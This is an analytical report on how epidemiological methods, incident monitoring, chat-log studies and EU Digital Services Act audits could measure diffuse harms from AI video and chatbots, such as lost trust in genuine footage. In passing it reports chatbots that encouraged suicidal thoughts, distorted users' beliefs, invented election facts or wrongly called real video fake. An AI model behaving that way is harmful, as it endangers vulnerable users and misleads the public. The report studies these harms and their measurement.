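The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that a small risk to many people can cause more illness than a large risk to a few. In the figures he used, women under 30 had half of all babies with Down's syndrome, even though each woman's risk was very low, because so many mothers were young. Women of 40 and over had a much higher risk but only 13% of these babies. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, found the same pattern in dementia, where most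 cases over 29 years of follow-up arose among people at normal risk.

Some harms are concentrated in a small group. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, explains that protecting such a group can be more efficient. Exposure to fake news is similarly concentrated, but the liar's dividend is probably closer to Rose's pattern, because nearly everyone now knows that fakes exist.

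Measures aimed at everyone also expose everyone to their side effects. Rose warned about this himself, though *Combating Disease Mongering* says people have forgotten his warning. A national campaign to warn people about deepfakes would be an example, since viewers who were warned in the experiments described earlier became more likely to call real videos fake.

### Attributable fractions

The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without an exposure. Let p be the share of people exposed, and let RR be the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Then:

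attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Imagine a city of a million people where 1% of unexposed people fall ill each year.

| | Weak, widespread exposure | Strong, rare exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people exposed (p) | 60% | 1% |
| Relative risk (RR) | 1.1 | 5 |
| Cases among exposed people | 6,600 | 500 |
| Cases that the exposure added | 600 | 400 |
| All cases in the city | 10,600 | 10,400 |
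| Population attributable fraction | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Attributable share of cases among exposed people | 9% | 80% |

The weak exposure adds 50% more cases than the strong one, but its victims would do much worse in court. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness. The 80% figure for the strong exposure would meet that standard, but the 9% figure for the weak one would not. All 6,600 people who fell ill after the weak exposure could therefore lose, although 600 of them would have stayed well without it.

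*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, gives the general rule that a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50%, provided that the claimant doesn't differ in relevant ways from the people studied. The calculation gives only a lower bound, partly because an exposure can bring on an illness that would have come later anyway, which courts also count as causing it. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't rule out the exposure as the cause. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* says that treating the attributable share as the probability of causation is a common fallacy.

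Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for claimants who can't identify the company responsible. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California Supreme Court case, involved women with cancers linked to DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women did not know which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to sue manufacturers who together had a substantial share of the market. Under this approach, called market-share liability, each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

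A similar rule could divide responsibility among five companies with rival video models, but only after a claimant had shown that AI video had caused the harm. The women could show the cause because their type of cancer was otherwise very rare in young women, whereas people have always had many reasons to disbelieve a stranger's video. A regulator is in a better position than a court because it can act on the 600 extra cases without knowing whose they were.

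Attributable fractions are easy to misread. Levine explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2006) that the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a case may need several causes at once. If viewers reject a flood video only because they have seen many fakes and distrust the person who posted it, and neither reason would be enough alone, the rejection counts fully toward both fractions. The fraction also tends to grow when researchers define the exposure more broadly. In Levine's extreme example, a researcher who counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could attribute 100% of cases to it. Defining exposure to AI-generated images as ever having seen one would be nearly as uninformative.

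Levine's most important point for a release decision is that the fraction has a practical meaning only if someone can say what would remove the extra risk. Withholding one model, labelling all synthetic video and banning video generators would affect trust by different amounts. A fraction for "AI video" as a whole comes closest to describing the effect of a ban, but a developer is deciding whether to release one model.

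### The Red Book and low doses

Regulators rarely have good data on people at the doses that matter. By the early 1980s, according to Bogen's essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, American agencies were producing wildly different estimates of chemical risks from the same studies, because they filled the gaps with different assumptions. In 1983 the National Research Council published a report, usually called the Red Book, that divided risk assessment into four stages. For a new video generator they would be:

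1. Hazard identification: can synthetic video make people doubt genuine footage at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the doubt change with the number of clips a person sees?
3. Exposure assessment: how many people will see how many clips?
4. Risk characterization: how many people will reject genuine footage as a result, and how uncertain is that number?

The Red Book separated assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, which it called risk management. Bogen thinks AI companies often blur the two. When a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders may be unable to tell how much the developer's choice of tests had already determined that conclusion.

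The dose-response stage has caused the longest dispute. Suppose a trial finds that people who watch 100 synthetic clips a day for a month become 5 percentage points less likely to accept a genuine clip, but the public will see only two a day. If the effect is proportional to the dose even at low doses, as the linear no-threshold model assumes, acceptance will fall by 0.1 points, so 50,000 fewer people will accept the clip in a country of 50 million adults. If fewer than ten clips a day have no effect, nobody will be affected. Both models fit the trial's result equally well. Detecting a drop of 0.1 points directly would require about 3.4 million people in each group, by the rule of thumb given earlier and assuming that 70% initially accept the clip.

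Other curves are possible. If people learn from the first few clips that convincing fakes exist, those clips might do most of the damage, and the linear estimate would be too low. A few obvious fakes might instead make people better at spotting fakes without making them doubt anything real.

When the Food and Drug Administration banned artificial sweeteners because of cancers in rats, critics of American food law raised the same problem, calling the rats' doses unrealistic. Radiation regulators have used the linear model since the 1950s, and in 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider the model and to adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. He said in the order that the existing approach lacked a sound scientific basis, but Bogen objects that he cited no evidence for this.

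Synthetic video has no agreed default model, so a developer that chose its own curve could report either 50,000 people affected or none, and defend either figure. A regulator could limit this choice by setting a default in advance and requiring developers to show how much the estimate changes under other curves.

### Who is exposed, and to what

Exposure to AI is harder to define than exposure to a chemical. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between personal and ambient exposure. Personal exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and shared information. For example, an AI may decide the insurance claim of someone who has never opened ChatGPT. The two overlap, as the paper acknowledges, because someone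 scrolling through a feed chooses to look but doesn't choose what the algorithm shows.

They also describe four roles that AI can play in a study. Their examples mostly concern health, but all four apply to trust in news.

| Role of AI | Meaning | Example for trust in news |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI affects the outcome | Watching synthetic clips makes people trust genuine footage less |
| Confounder | AI affects both the supposed cause and the outcome | A recommendation algorithm shows some people more political news and also more attacks on journalists |
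| Mediator | AI passes on the effect of something else | An election leads campaigns to make fakes, and the fakes lower trust |
| Effect modifier | AI changes the strength of another effect | A politician's denial of a real recording works better once fakes are common |

The liar's dividend is an example of effect modification, so researchers could miss it if they asked only whether trust has fallen. They would need to measure how well denials work when synthetic video is rare and again when it is common. The large American experiments on the subject ended in November 2022, so repeating them with the same stories and wording would be a fairly direct test. Parikh and colleagues also have little direct evidence that AI acts as a mediator or modifier in health, and they present both roles as hypotheses.

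AI companies have detailed records of their users but lack a population denominator, the number of people in the whole population from which the cases come. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The rest would be missing from a company's logs. Parikh and colleagues compare research on such logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Without data on non-users, nobody can calculate p or RR in the formula for attributable fractions.

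National surveys include non-users, but Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health. They outline a study of chatbot use and depression to show what is missing. The study's design could be adapted to measure trust in news.

| | Their design for depression | A version for trust in news |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression | A random sample of adults, including people who never use AI |
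| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from self-reports and app logs | Synthetic clips seen over 12 months, from self-reports and volunteers' feeds, plus how common such clips are in their language |
| Outcome | A new depressive episode, from a questionnaire or a clinical diagnosis | The change in the share of genuine news clips that a person accepts when fakes are mixed in |
| Confounders | Earlier mental health, social and economic position, social media use, friendships | Earlier trust, political views, age, interest in news, other media use |
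| Risk of reversed cause and effect | Adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots | People who distrust journalists may follow accounts that post fakes |
| What changes during the study | The chatbot | The generators, the feeds and the news itself |

The comparison group is weaker in the news version of the study. An adolescent who doesn't use a chatbot avoids most of its effect on mood, but synthetic clips also affect adults who don't see them, so comparing those adults with adults who do would capture only part of the harm.

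### Counting incidents

Researchers can also wait for harm to occur and count it. Public databases already collect news reports of AI incidents, but a rising count could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating harm and exposure for two periods and comparing the trends.

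They begin with a monitoring question, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. They then look for the best available evidence, in four tiers:

1. Read the figure from an authoritative source.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

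Abstaining counts as a finding, because it shows that the evidence can't support even a rough estimate.

The method works well for self-driving cars, since American companies must report crashes. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the cars drove more than three times as far, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9 to about 5.

Their main example concerns Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

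| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking this support (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | About 60% | About 33% | Down by almost half |

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while the harm per exposure falls. After allowing for errors in the estimates, they gave that label a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", in which both exposure and the harm per exposure grow. Total harm can still grow when a pattern is "mitigating", and here there were about 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before.

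The estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data. Nobody had published a count of these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to every chatbot. They took the harmful share from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so it may be too high for ordinary ones. The estimated improvement is therefore based largely on what OpenAI reported about its newer models, applied to competitors that might have improved more or less.

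They made no judgment about deepfake investment scams. Losses from investment fraud were rising, but they could not tell whether each attempt had become more or less successful, because nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. They also warn that databases built on news reports mostly miss slow, diffuse harms.

### Whether lost trust can be a case

Epidemiologists need a case definition, a rule that lets different observers count the same thing. A simple rule for lost trust would count many people it shouldn't. For example, researchers could test people on ten genuine clips mixed with fakes, and count anyone who used to accept 80% of genuine clips and now accepts fewer than seven of the ten. About 12% of people whose judgement had not changed would meet this definition by chance. With fifty clips and the same 70% cutoff, about 3% still would, and these false cases could easily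 outnumber the real ones. The definition would also include people who had sensibly become more cautious.

Counting recordings may be easier than counting people. Among genuine recordings that embarrassed a politician, researchers could count how many the politician falsely called AI-generated each year. Donald Trump's comment on the White House video would probably qualify. Fact-checkers could find many of the denials, and researchers could estimate the exposure by sampling embarrassing recordings that news organisations had authenticated. This would measure attempts to claim the liar's dividend, but not whether people believed them. Few commenters believed Mubarak Ardol, for instance.

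A fire service could count something closer to the harm by recording every genuine emergency video that staff set aside as a suspected fake, along with the total number of videos it received. Two observers would usually agree on such a case once the facts were known. But the numbers would be small, and they would leave out cases outside the service, such as a family who ignored a neighbour's video of a rising river.

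Some consequences of lost trust can therefore have a case definition, but trust is more like blood pressure than a disease. Everybody has some level of it, and the shift in the whole distribution matters. Trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations after the German newspaper's quiz. If trust follows a bell curve and everyone's fell by that amount, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from about 2.3% to 2.6%. In a country of 50 million adults, roughly 140,000 more people would have very low trust, although no individual would have changed enough for a survey to detect. Mengesha and colleagues likewise recommend population surveys for harms too diffuse for anyone to report.

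### What chat logs can measure

Chat logs are better suited to harms that occur within a conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software designed to protect users' privacy to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Their Anthropic-led study, *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values.

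| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude wrote | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
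| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Testers who tried a thousand ordinary prompts would probably find one such conversation or none.

Even a small rate of classification errors can distort rates this low. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. That agreement is good for most purposes, but if the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms. But the signs of actual harm probably miss many cases, because a user who never notices the problem, or never returns to mention it, leaves no sign in the log. Sharma and colleagues describe the figures for actual harm as likely lower bounds and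 caution against reading any of their rates as precise.

The study also can't show how many people are affected, because it examined each conversation separately. Suppose every user has 500 conversations a year. If the severe conversations are spread randomly across users, nearly a third of users will have at least one. If they all come from a few users whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076% of users will. A company could narrow this range by following the same users over time, although protecting their privacy would then be harder.

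In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people were giving ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that relied on ratings might count them as successes.

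Logs could also help with public information. A developer could find conversations in which people ask whether a video is real, then measure how often its chatbot calls a genuine one fake, as Grok did with Netanyahu's press conference. This would give a usable rate for that error, but it would not cover people who scrolled past the flood video without asking anyone.

### When everyone is exposed

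Comparing individuals cannot identify a cause to which all of them are equally exposed. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001), a commentary on Rose, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Researchers who compared its members would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. The commentary also reports that, in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Similarly, AI could explain very little of why some people distrust video more than others and still be the main reason that a country distrusts it more than before.

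Researchers can instead compare whole populations, such as countries where synthetic video is common and countries where it is rare. The standard objection is that this risks the ecological fallacy, which is to assume that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them. Trust might be lower in the countries with more synthetic video, but mainly among people who never watch any. Marmot replies that the group is sometimes the right thing to study. If villages with clean water have healthier children, the most useful question may be why the villages differ. Ambient exposure to synthetic video resembles a village's water supply, so a fall in trust among people who never watch any could be part of the effect.

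Confounding is a more serious problem for these comparisons. Countries with a lot of synthetic video may also have bitter elections or a weaker press. The same problem arises among individuals, and the formula for attributable fractions given earlier is guaranteed to work only without confounding, as *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* explains. Khosravi and Mansournia (2019), in *Issues with incorrect computing of population attributable fraction (PAF)*, criticised an estimate of the lung cancer due to coal-fired power stations partly on these grounds, since it came from a comparison of countries. They recommended another formula:

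attributable fraction = share of cases who were exposed × (RR − 1) / RR

This allows researchers to use a relative risk that they have adjusted for confounders. It can't adjust for confounders that nobody measured.

Changes in policy or products can help, because they alter exposure for reasons unrelated to most people's trust. Parikh and colleagues suggest studying what happens when a platform changes its safety filters or a government passes a new law. Suppose a video app launches in one country six months before another. The share of genuine clips that people accept as real falls from 70% to 66% in the country with the app and from 72% to 71% in the country still waiting. Researchers would attribute the additional fall of 3 percentage points to the app if they had good reason to think acceptance would otherwise have changed equally in both countries. The estimate would be too small if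 clips made with the app also spread to the country still waiting.

Some harms may also take years to appear. Around 1961, according to Bogen, toxicologists at DuPont found signs that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", enlarged rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Doctors manage slow diseases partly by measuring early signs, such as blood pressure for heart disease. Early signs of declining trust might include how long editors take to verify a viewer's footage and how often people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Nobody has yet shown that these predict a lasting loss of trust, so a change in them would be a reason to investigate, not proof of harm.

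The model that caused an effect may be gone by the time the effect appears. A chemical stays the same while scientists study it, but developers constantly update their models, and a chatbot also adapts to each user. Researchers could study the properties of models instead of specific products. For example, they could record how realistic a generator's clips are, how much they cost and how easily a user can remove the labels, then test which of these properties is associated with a loss of trust. The results might apply to a new model with similar properties, but they would be much less reliable for a model that did something people had never seen.

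### What to prepare before release

Most of these methods depend on preparations that are cheap before a release and difficult or impossible afterwards. The clearest example is a baseline survey of how many people accept a genuine clip. If about 70% do, a random sample of roughly 8,000 adults gives the national figure to within one percentage point, and a second survey of similar size after the release could reliably detect a fall of about two points. Two surveys before the release would be better than one, because they would show whether trust was already falling.

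The same survey could repeat the liar's dividend experiment on part of its sample. If researchers used identical materials every year, they would eventually know whether false denials were becoming more effective. They could also record in advance which events count as cases, which dose-response model is the default, and how poor the evidence has to be before they abstain.

Developers would also have to record exposure: the dates of each version, the number of clips made in each country and language, and samples of typical output. A researcher in 2030 could not reconstruct these from memory or news reports. Parikh and colleagues propose registries of AI exposure and rules that require companies to share data, because companies now control most of the evidence about their own products. Even complete records from a developer would show how many clips people made but not who saw them, because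 the platforms that distribute the clips hold those records.

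## Audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires large platforms to look for harm to society as a whole. No equally broad duty has applied to AI developers for as long, so the Act is a useful test of what such a duty achieves. Since October 2025, the Act has also given approved researchers in the EU a legal way to get some of the records that platforms hold.

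The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They form a yearly cycle:

1. **Assessment (Article 34).** The company identifies and analyses "systemic risks" from the design, working or use of its service. It must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, public security, public health, gender-based violence, children and wellbeing.
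2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing how it recommends posts.
3. **Audit (Article 37).** It pays an independent firm to check whether it met its duties.
4. **Supervision.** It sends the reports to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes a version. The Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.
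5. **Research (Article 40).** Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and a wider group can use data that is already public.

As written, the EU's Digital Services Act covers harm that no single post causes. Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones and doesn't require anyone to trace them to particular posts, so a platform could have a risk to report even if every post on it is lawful and polite.

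### One risk, from the company to the regulator

The category closest to this report's subject is "civic discourse", roughly how people inform themselves and argue about public affairs. Companies published their first assessments in November 2024 and another set a year later. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by two civil society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, followed this risk through both sets and found little progress. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments running fake accounts, and treated their own ranking systems as neutral tools that such people misuse. They also treated protecting civic discourse mainly as protecting elections.

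The companies listed many countermeasures but gave no baselines, no outcome measures and no estimate of what would have happened without them. Liberties and EPD rated Meta "very weak", and Google and LinkedIn "weak", on whether an outsider could tell if their countermeasures worked. These ratings are campaigners' judgements, but readers can check for themselves whether the companies' reports include baselines.

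Companies' ratings of their own risks are hard to compare. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) found that Snapchat graded severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google used no scale. Companies usually rate a risk twice, before and after their countermeasures. Facebook lowered its rating from tier 4 to tier 2 for hate speech, and from tier 5 to tier 2 for child sexual abuse material. Without the data behind those numbers, a reader can't tell whether the countermeasures removed most of the danger or the company just expected them to.

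The first audits published under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gave each duty a separate opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Some duties are easy to audit, such as providing a button for reporting illegal posts. But the Act also requires companies to assess systemic risks "diligently", and there is no agreed test of whether a company has done so for risks to civic discourse. Auditors start from benchmarks that the company supplies. Daniel Holznagel, a German legal scholar, complained in *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025) that some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would presumably have been most useful.

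The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, then has to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Its first report came out in November 2025. Scott (2025) noted in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that regulators still depended on companies to flag problems. Watolla called the Board's report largely a descriptive compilation, with no information on how common each risk was or which countermeasures worked. She also says that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, though the sentence she quotes seems to mean the opposite. The fact-checkers' association EFCSN found the report useful in one respect, because platforms that were losing interest in disinformation had now listed it as a systemic risk in their own words.

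The second report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on assessments of 25 services and discussed AI at greater length than the first. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, told the Board that realistic AI-made content about current events was "displacing legitimate coverage". Democracy Reporting International, which works on elections, said that chatbots had invented facts about candidates and voting rules when asked ordinary questions. The Board's list of public security risks included old videos of bombings or large protests presented as current events, and disinformation about crises such as floods. The Board still did not single out any countermeasure as good practice, and it did not estimate the size of any of these effects.

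The last stage is enforcement. In November 2024 a little-known candidate who had campaigned heavily on TikTok won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. On 5 December the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data, and on 17 December it opened proceedings over whether the company had properly assessed and reduced risks to elections. Almost two years later, the Commission's public record listed no fine against TikTok. The Commission had also opened a case against X in December 2023 that included civic discourse. It fined X €120 million two years later, but for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers.

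The only other fines by early November 2026 were €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress, both online marketplaces. An investigator can buy a toy and check whether it is illegal, which is much easier than showing that public debate has got worse. Much of the other enforcement in 2026 concerned children's safety and addictive design, the two subjects that Sarah K (2026) highlights in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

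One of these cases concerns harm that builds up across many items. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, a press release of 6 November 2026, the European Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which TikTok recommends more videos about sadness or body image the more of them someone watches. A moderator who checked the videos one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials told reporters that they had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok can still contest the finding. This harm is easier to investigate than a general loss of trust because it has an identifiable victim with a viewing history.

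### Assessing a feature before its launch

A yearly assessment would come too late for a feature launched the month before, so Article 34 also requires companies to assess any function likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks before they deploy it. This requirement is the part of the Act most like pre-deployment evaluation, and it has mattered in at least one case.

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as shopping vouchers. On 17 April the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment for the app. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended them itself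 two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

The Commission only had to point to a missing document and a plausible danger. It did not have to show that TikTok Lite had made anyone addicted, which would have taken a long study of existing users. The speed depended on favourable facts: the feature was separate from the main app, it was new in two countries, and TikTok could remove it without disrupting its business. The case also leaves open what would have happened if TikTok had submitted a long, reassuring document on time.

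In a second case, which involves AI directly, the Commission began investigating X in January 2026 after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's functions before deploying them. Its record showed no finding on this by early November.

### ChatGPT comes under the Act

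On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for audits and open some data to researchers.

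The label is slightly odd, since most people don't think of ChatGPT as a search engine. A Commission source told Agence Europe that it resembles one because it can send people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. (X's own designation already brings Grok within the Commission's reach.)

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. They also expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, because the Act lists harm to media pluralism among the risks. Researchers could then request data to check. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, is already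 using the Act to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

OpenAI's first assessment will arrive about four years after it launched ChatGPT, so it is a poor example of testing before release. But the duty to assess critical new functions in advance will apply from then on. It is not settled whether a new model behind the same search box counts as a new function. If it does, OpenAI will have to consider effects on civic discourse before some of its releases in Europe, though only for ChatGPT and only through an assessment that it largely designs itself.

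The company in the flood story might not have to do any of this. The Act's strictest duties would apply to its video model only if people used it through a designated service, or if the company ran its own platform with 45 million users in the EU. The platforms that spread the clips would have to assess the risk, but they can't change the model.

### Whether audits check procedure instead of harm

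In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described audits as "rituals of verification". Quality is often hard to observe, so auditors check whether an organisation has a system for controlling it, and the organisation gets better at setting up such systems without necessarily improving quality. Critics of platform audits similarly complain that an auditor can truthfully confirm that a company held workshops, scored its risks and approved a plan, while the harms those steps were meant to reduce get worse.

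Meta's scam advertisements seem to support this. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and address them properly. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, some with AI-made footage of public figures recommending an investment. Meta had identified the risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, but the risk stayed largely unchanged. The Act also required yearly audits over this period. The Commission announced its preliminary finding two years and seven months after it opened the case.

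The critics are right that the paperwork didn't prevent these harms, but it helped regulators afterwards. Meta had reported the scams four times, so it can hardly tell the Commission that nobody could have foreseen them. TikTok had named some of the dangers of its feed in its own assessments, and the Commission now accuses it of failing to analyse those dangers. Regulators can also compare a written forecast with what happened. In the case against Temu, investigators bought goods from the site and compared them with the company's risk assessment, which, in the Commission's preliminary view, relied on general facts about the industry instead of facts about Temu.

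This reply works only if someone can measure the outcome independently. Investigators could count scam advertisements and buy toys. But there is no agreed measure for civic discourse, so a company could repeat the same vague assessment for ten years and no one could show it was wrong. Someone has to observe how the platform affects people, since better audits of procedure won't solve this problem.

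### Test accounts and donated data

Researchers can learn a good deal about a recommendation system without the company's help. In a test-account audit, they write software that poses as users. They create, say, 200 accounts, have half of them watch conservative videos and half liberal ones, and record what the platform recommends to each. Because the accounts differ only in viewing history, the researchers can attribute any difference in the recommendations to it.

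*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 test accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos that matched an account's politics, which was a bigger problem for accounts on the far right. But test accounts don't choose videos out of opinion or boredom, as real viewers do. *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tried to address this with accounts that first replayed a real person's viewing history. One account then kept copying that person, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did, and the difference was larger for people who watched a lot of it.

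An audit that finds partisan recommendations can't show that the recommendations made anyone partisan, because people might have chosen something more partisan on their own. Similarly, testers could create chatbot accounts with different histories and compare the news each one receives, but they wouldn't learn what users would have read without the chatbot.

Donated data fill part of this gap. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them and what they click. *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023), whose title is its main result, used such an extension. Volunteers are not a random sample, and companies have sometimes objected. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch shut down a study of Instagram, for which about 1,500 people had donated data, after what it described as a threat from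 Facebook. The Digital Services Act has since strengthened researchers' position. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, asked outside researchers about their difficulties and found that many were practical rather than conceptual. The researchers were willing to study possible systemic risks even though nobody had defined the term precisely.

Neither method shows whether a platform changes people's minds. For that, researchers have to change what people see.

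### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest such experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Outside academics worked with researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, and published the main results in 2023 and 2024. They recruited consenting users, changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group, and surveyed everyone several times. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran two experiments, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran another, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to stop using the platforms.

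| What changed | Participants | Length | Effect on political polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, in place of the algorithm's order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
| About a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
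| No use of the platform | About 20,000 on Facebook and 16,000 on Instagram | Six weeks | Close to zero |

People whose feeds put the newest posts first spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources. People whose feeds had no reshared posts saw less political news and ended up knowing less of it. But these changes in exposure did not measurably change people's attitudes. A forecaster who assumed they would, as forecasts from bulk tests tend to, would have been wrong in every case.

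Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect on polarization, but they could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. The German newspaper's AI quiz lowered trust by 0.05, and an effect of that size on polarization could have gone unnoticed.

### Meta's emergency changes

In early November 2020, partway through the experiments, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the comparison group in the newest-first experiment, which used the algorithm, was then using an unusually cautious version of it. The paper estimates that the share of misinformation in what users saw fell by at least 24%.

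Suppose 4% of the posts in an ordinary algorithmic feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 5% in a newest-first feed. The algorithm then reduces such posts by 1 percentage point. If an experiment runs while emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure to 3%, the measured reduction is 2 points, twice the usual effect. That result is accurate for the weeks of the experiment but overstates how much the algorithm reduced such posts before and after them.

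This criticism is strongest for the results on misinformation. It doesn't explain the lack of a detectable effect on polarization, since three other changes to people's use of Facebook had no detectable effect on it either. But it shows how much outside researchers depend on a company to tell them what it has changed. Anyone running a month-long trial of a chatbot would need the developer either to leave the model unchanged or to keep a dated log of every change.

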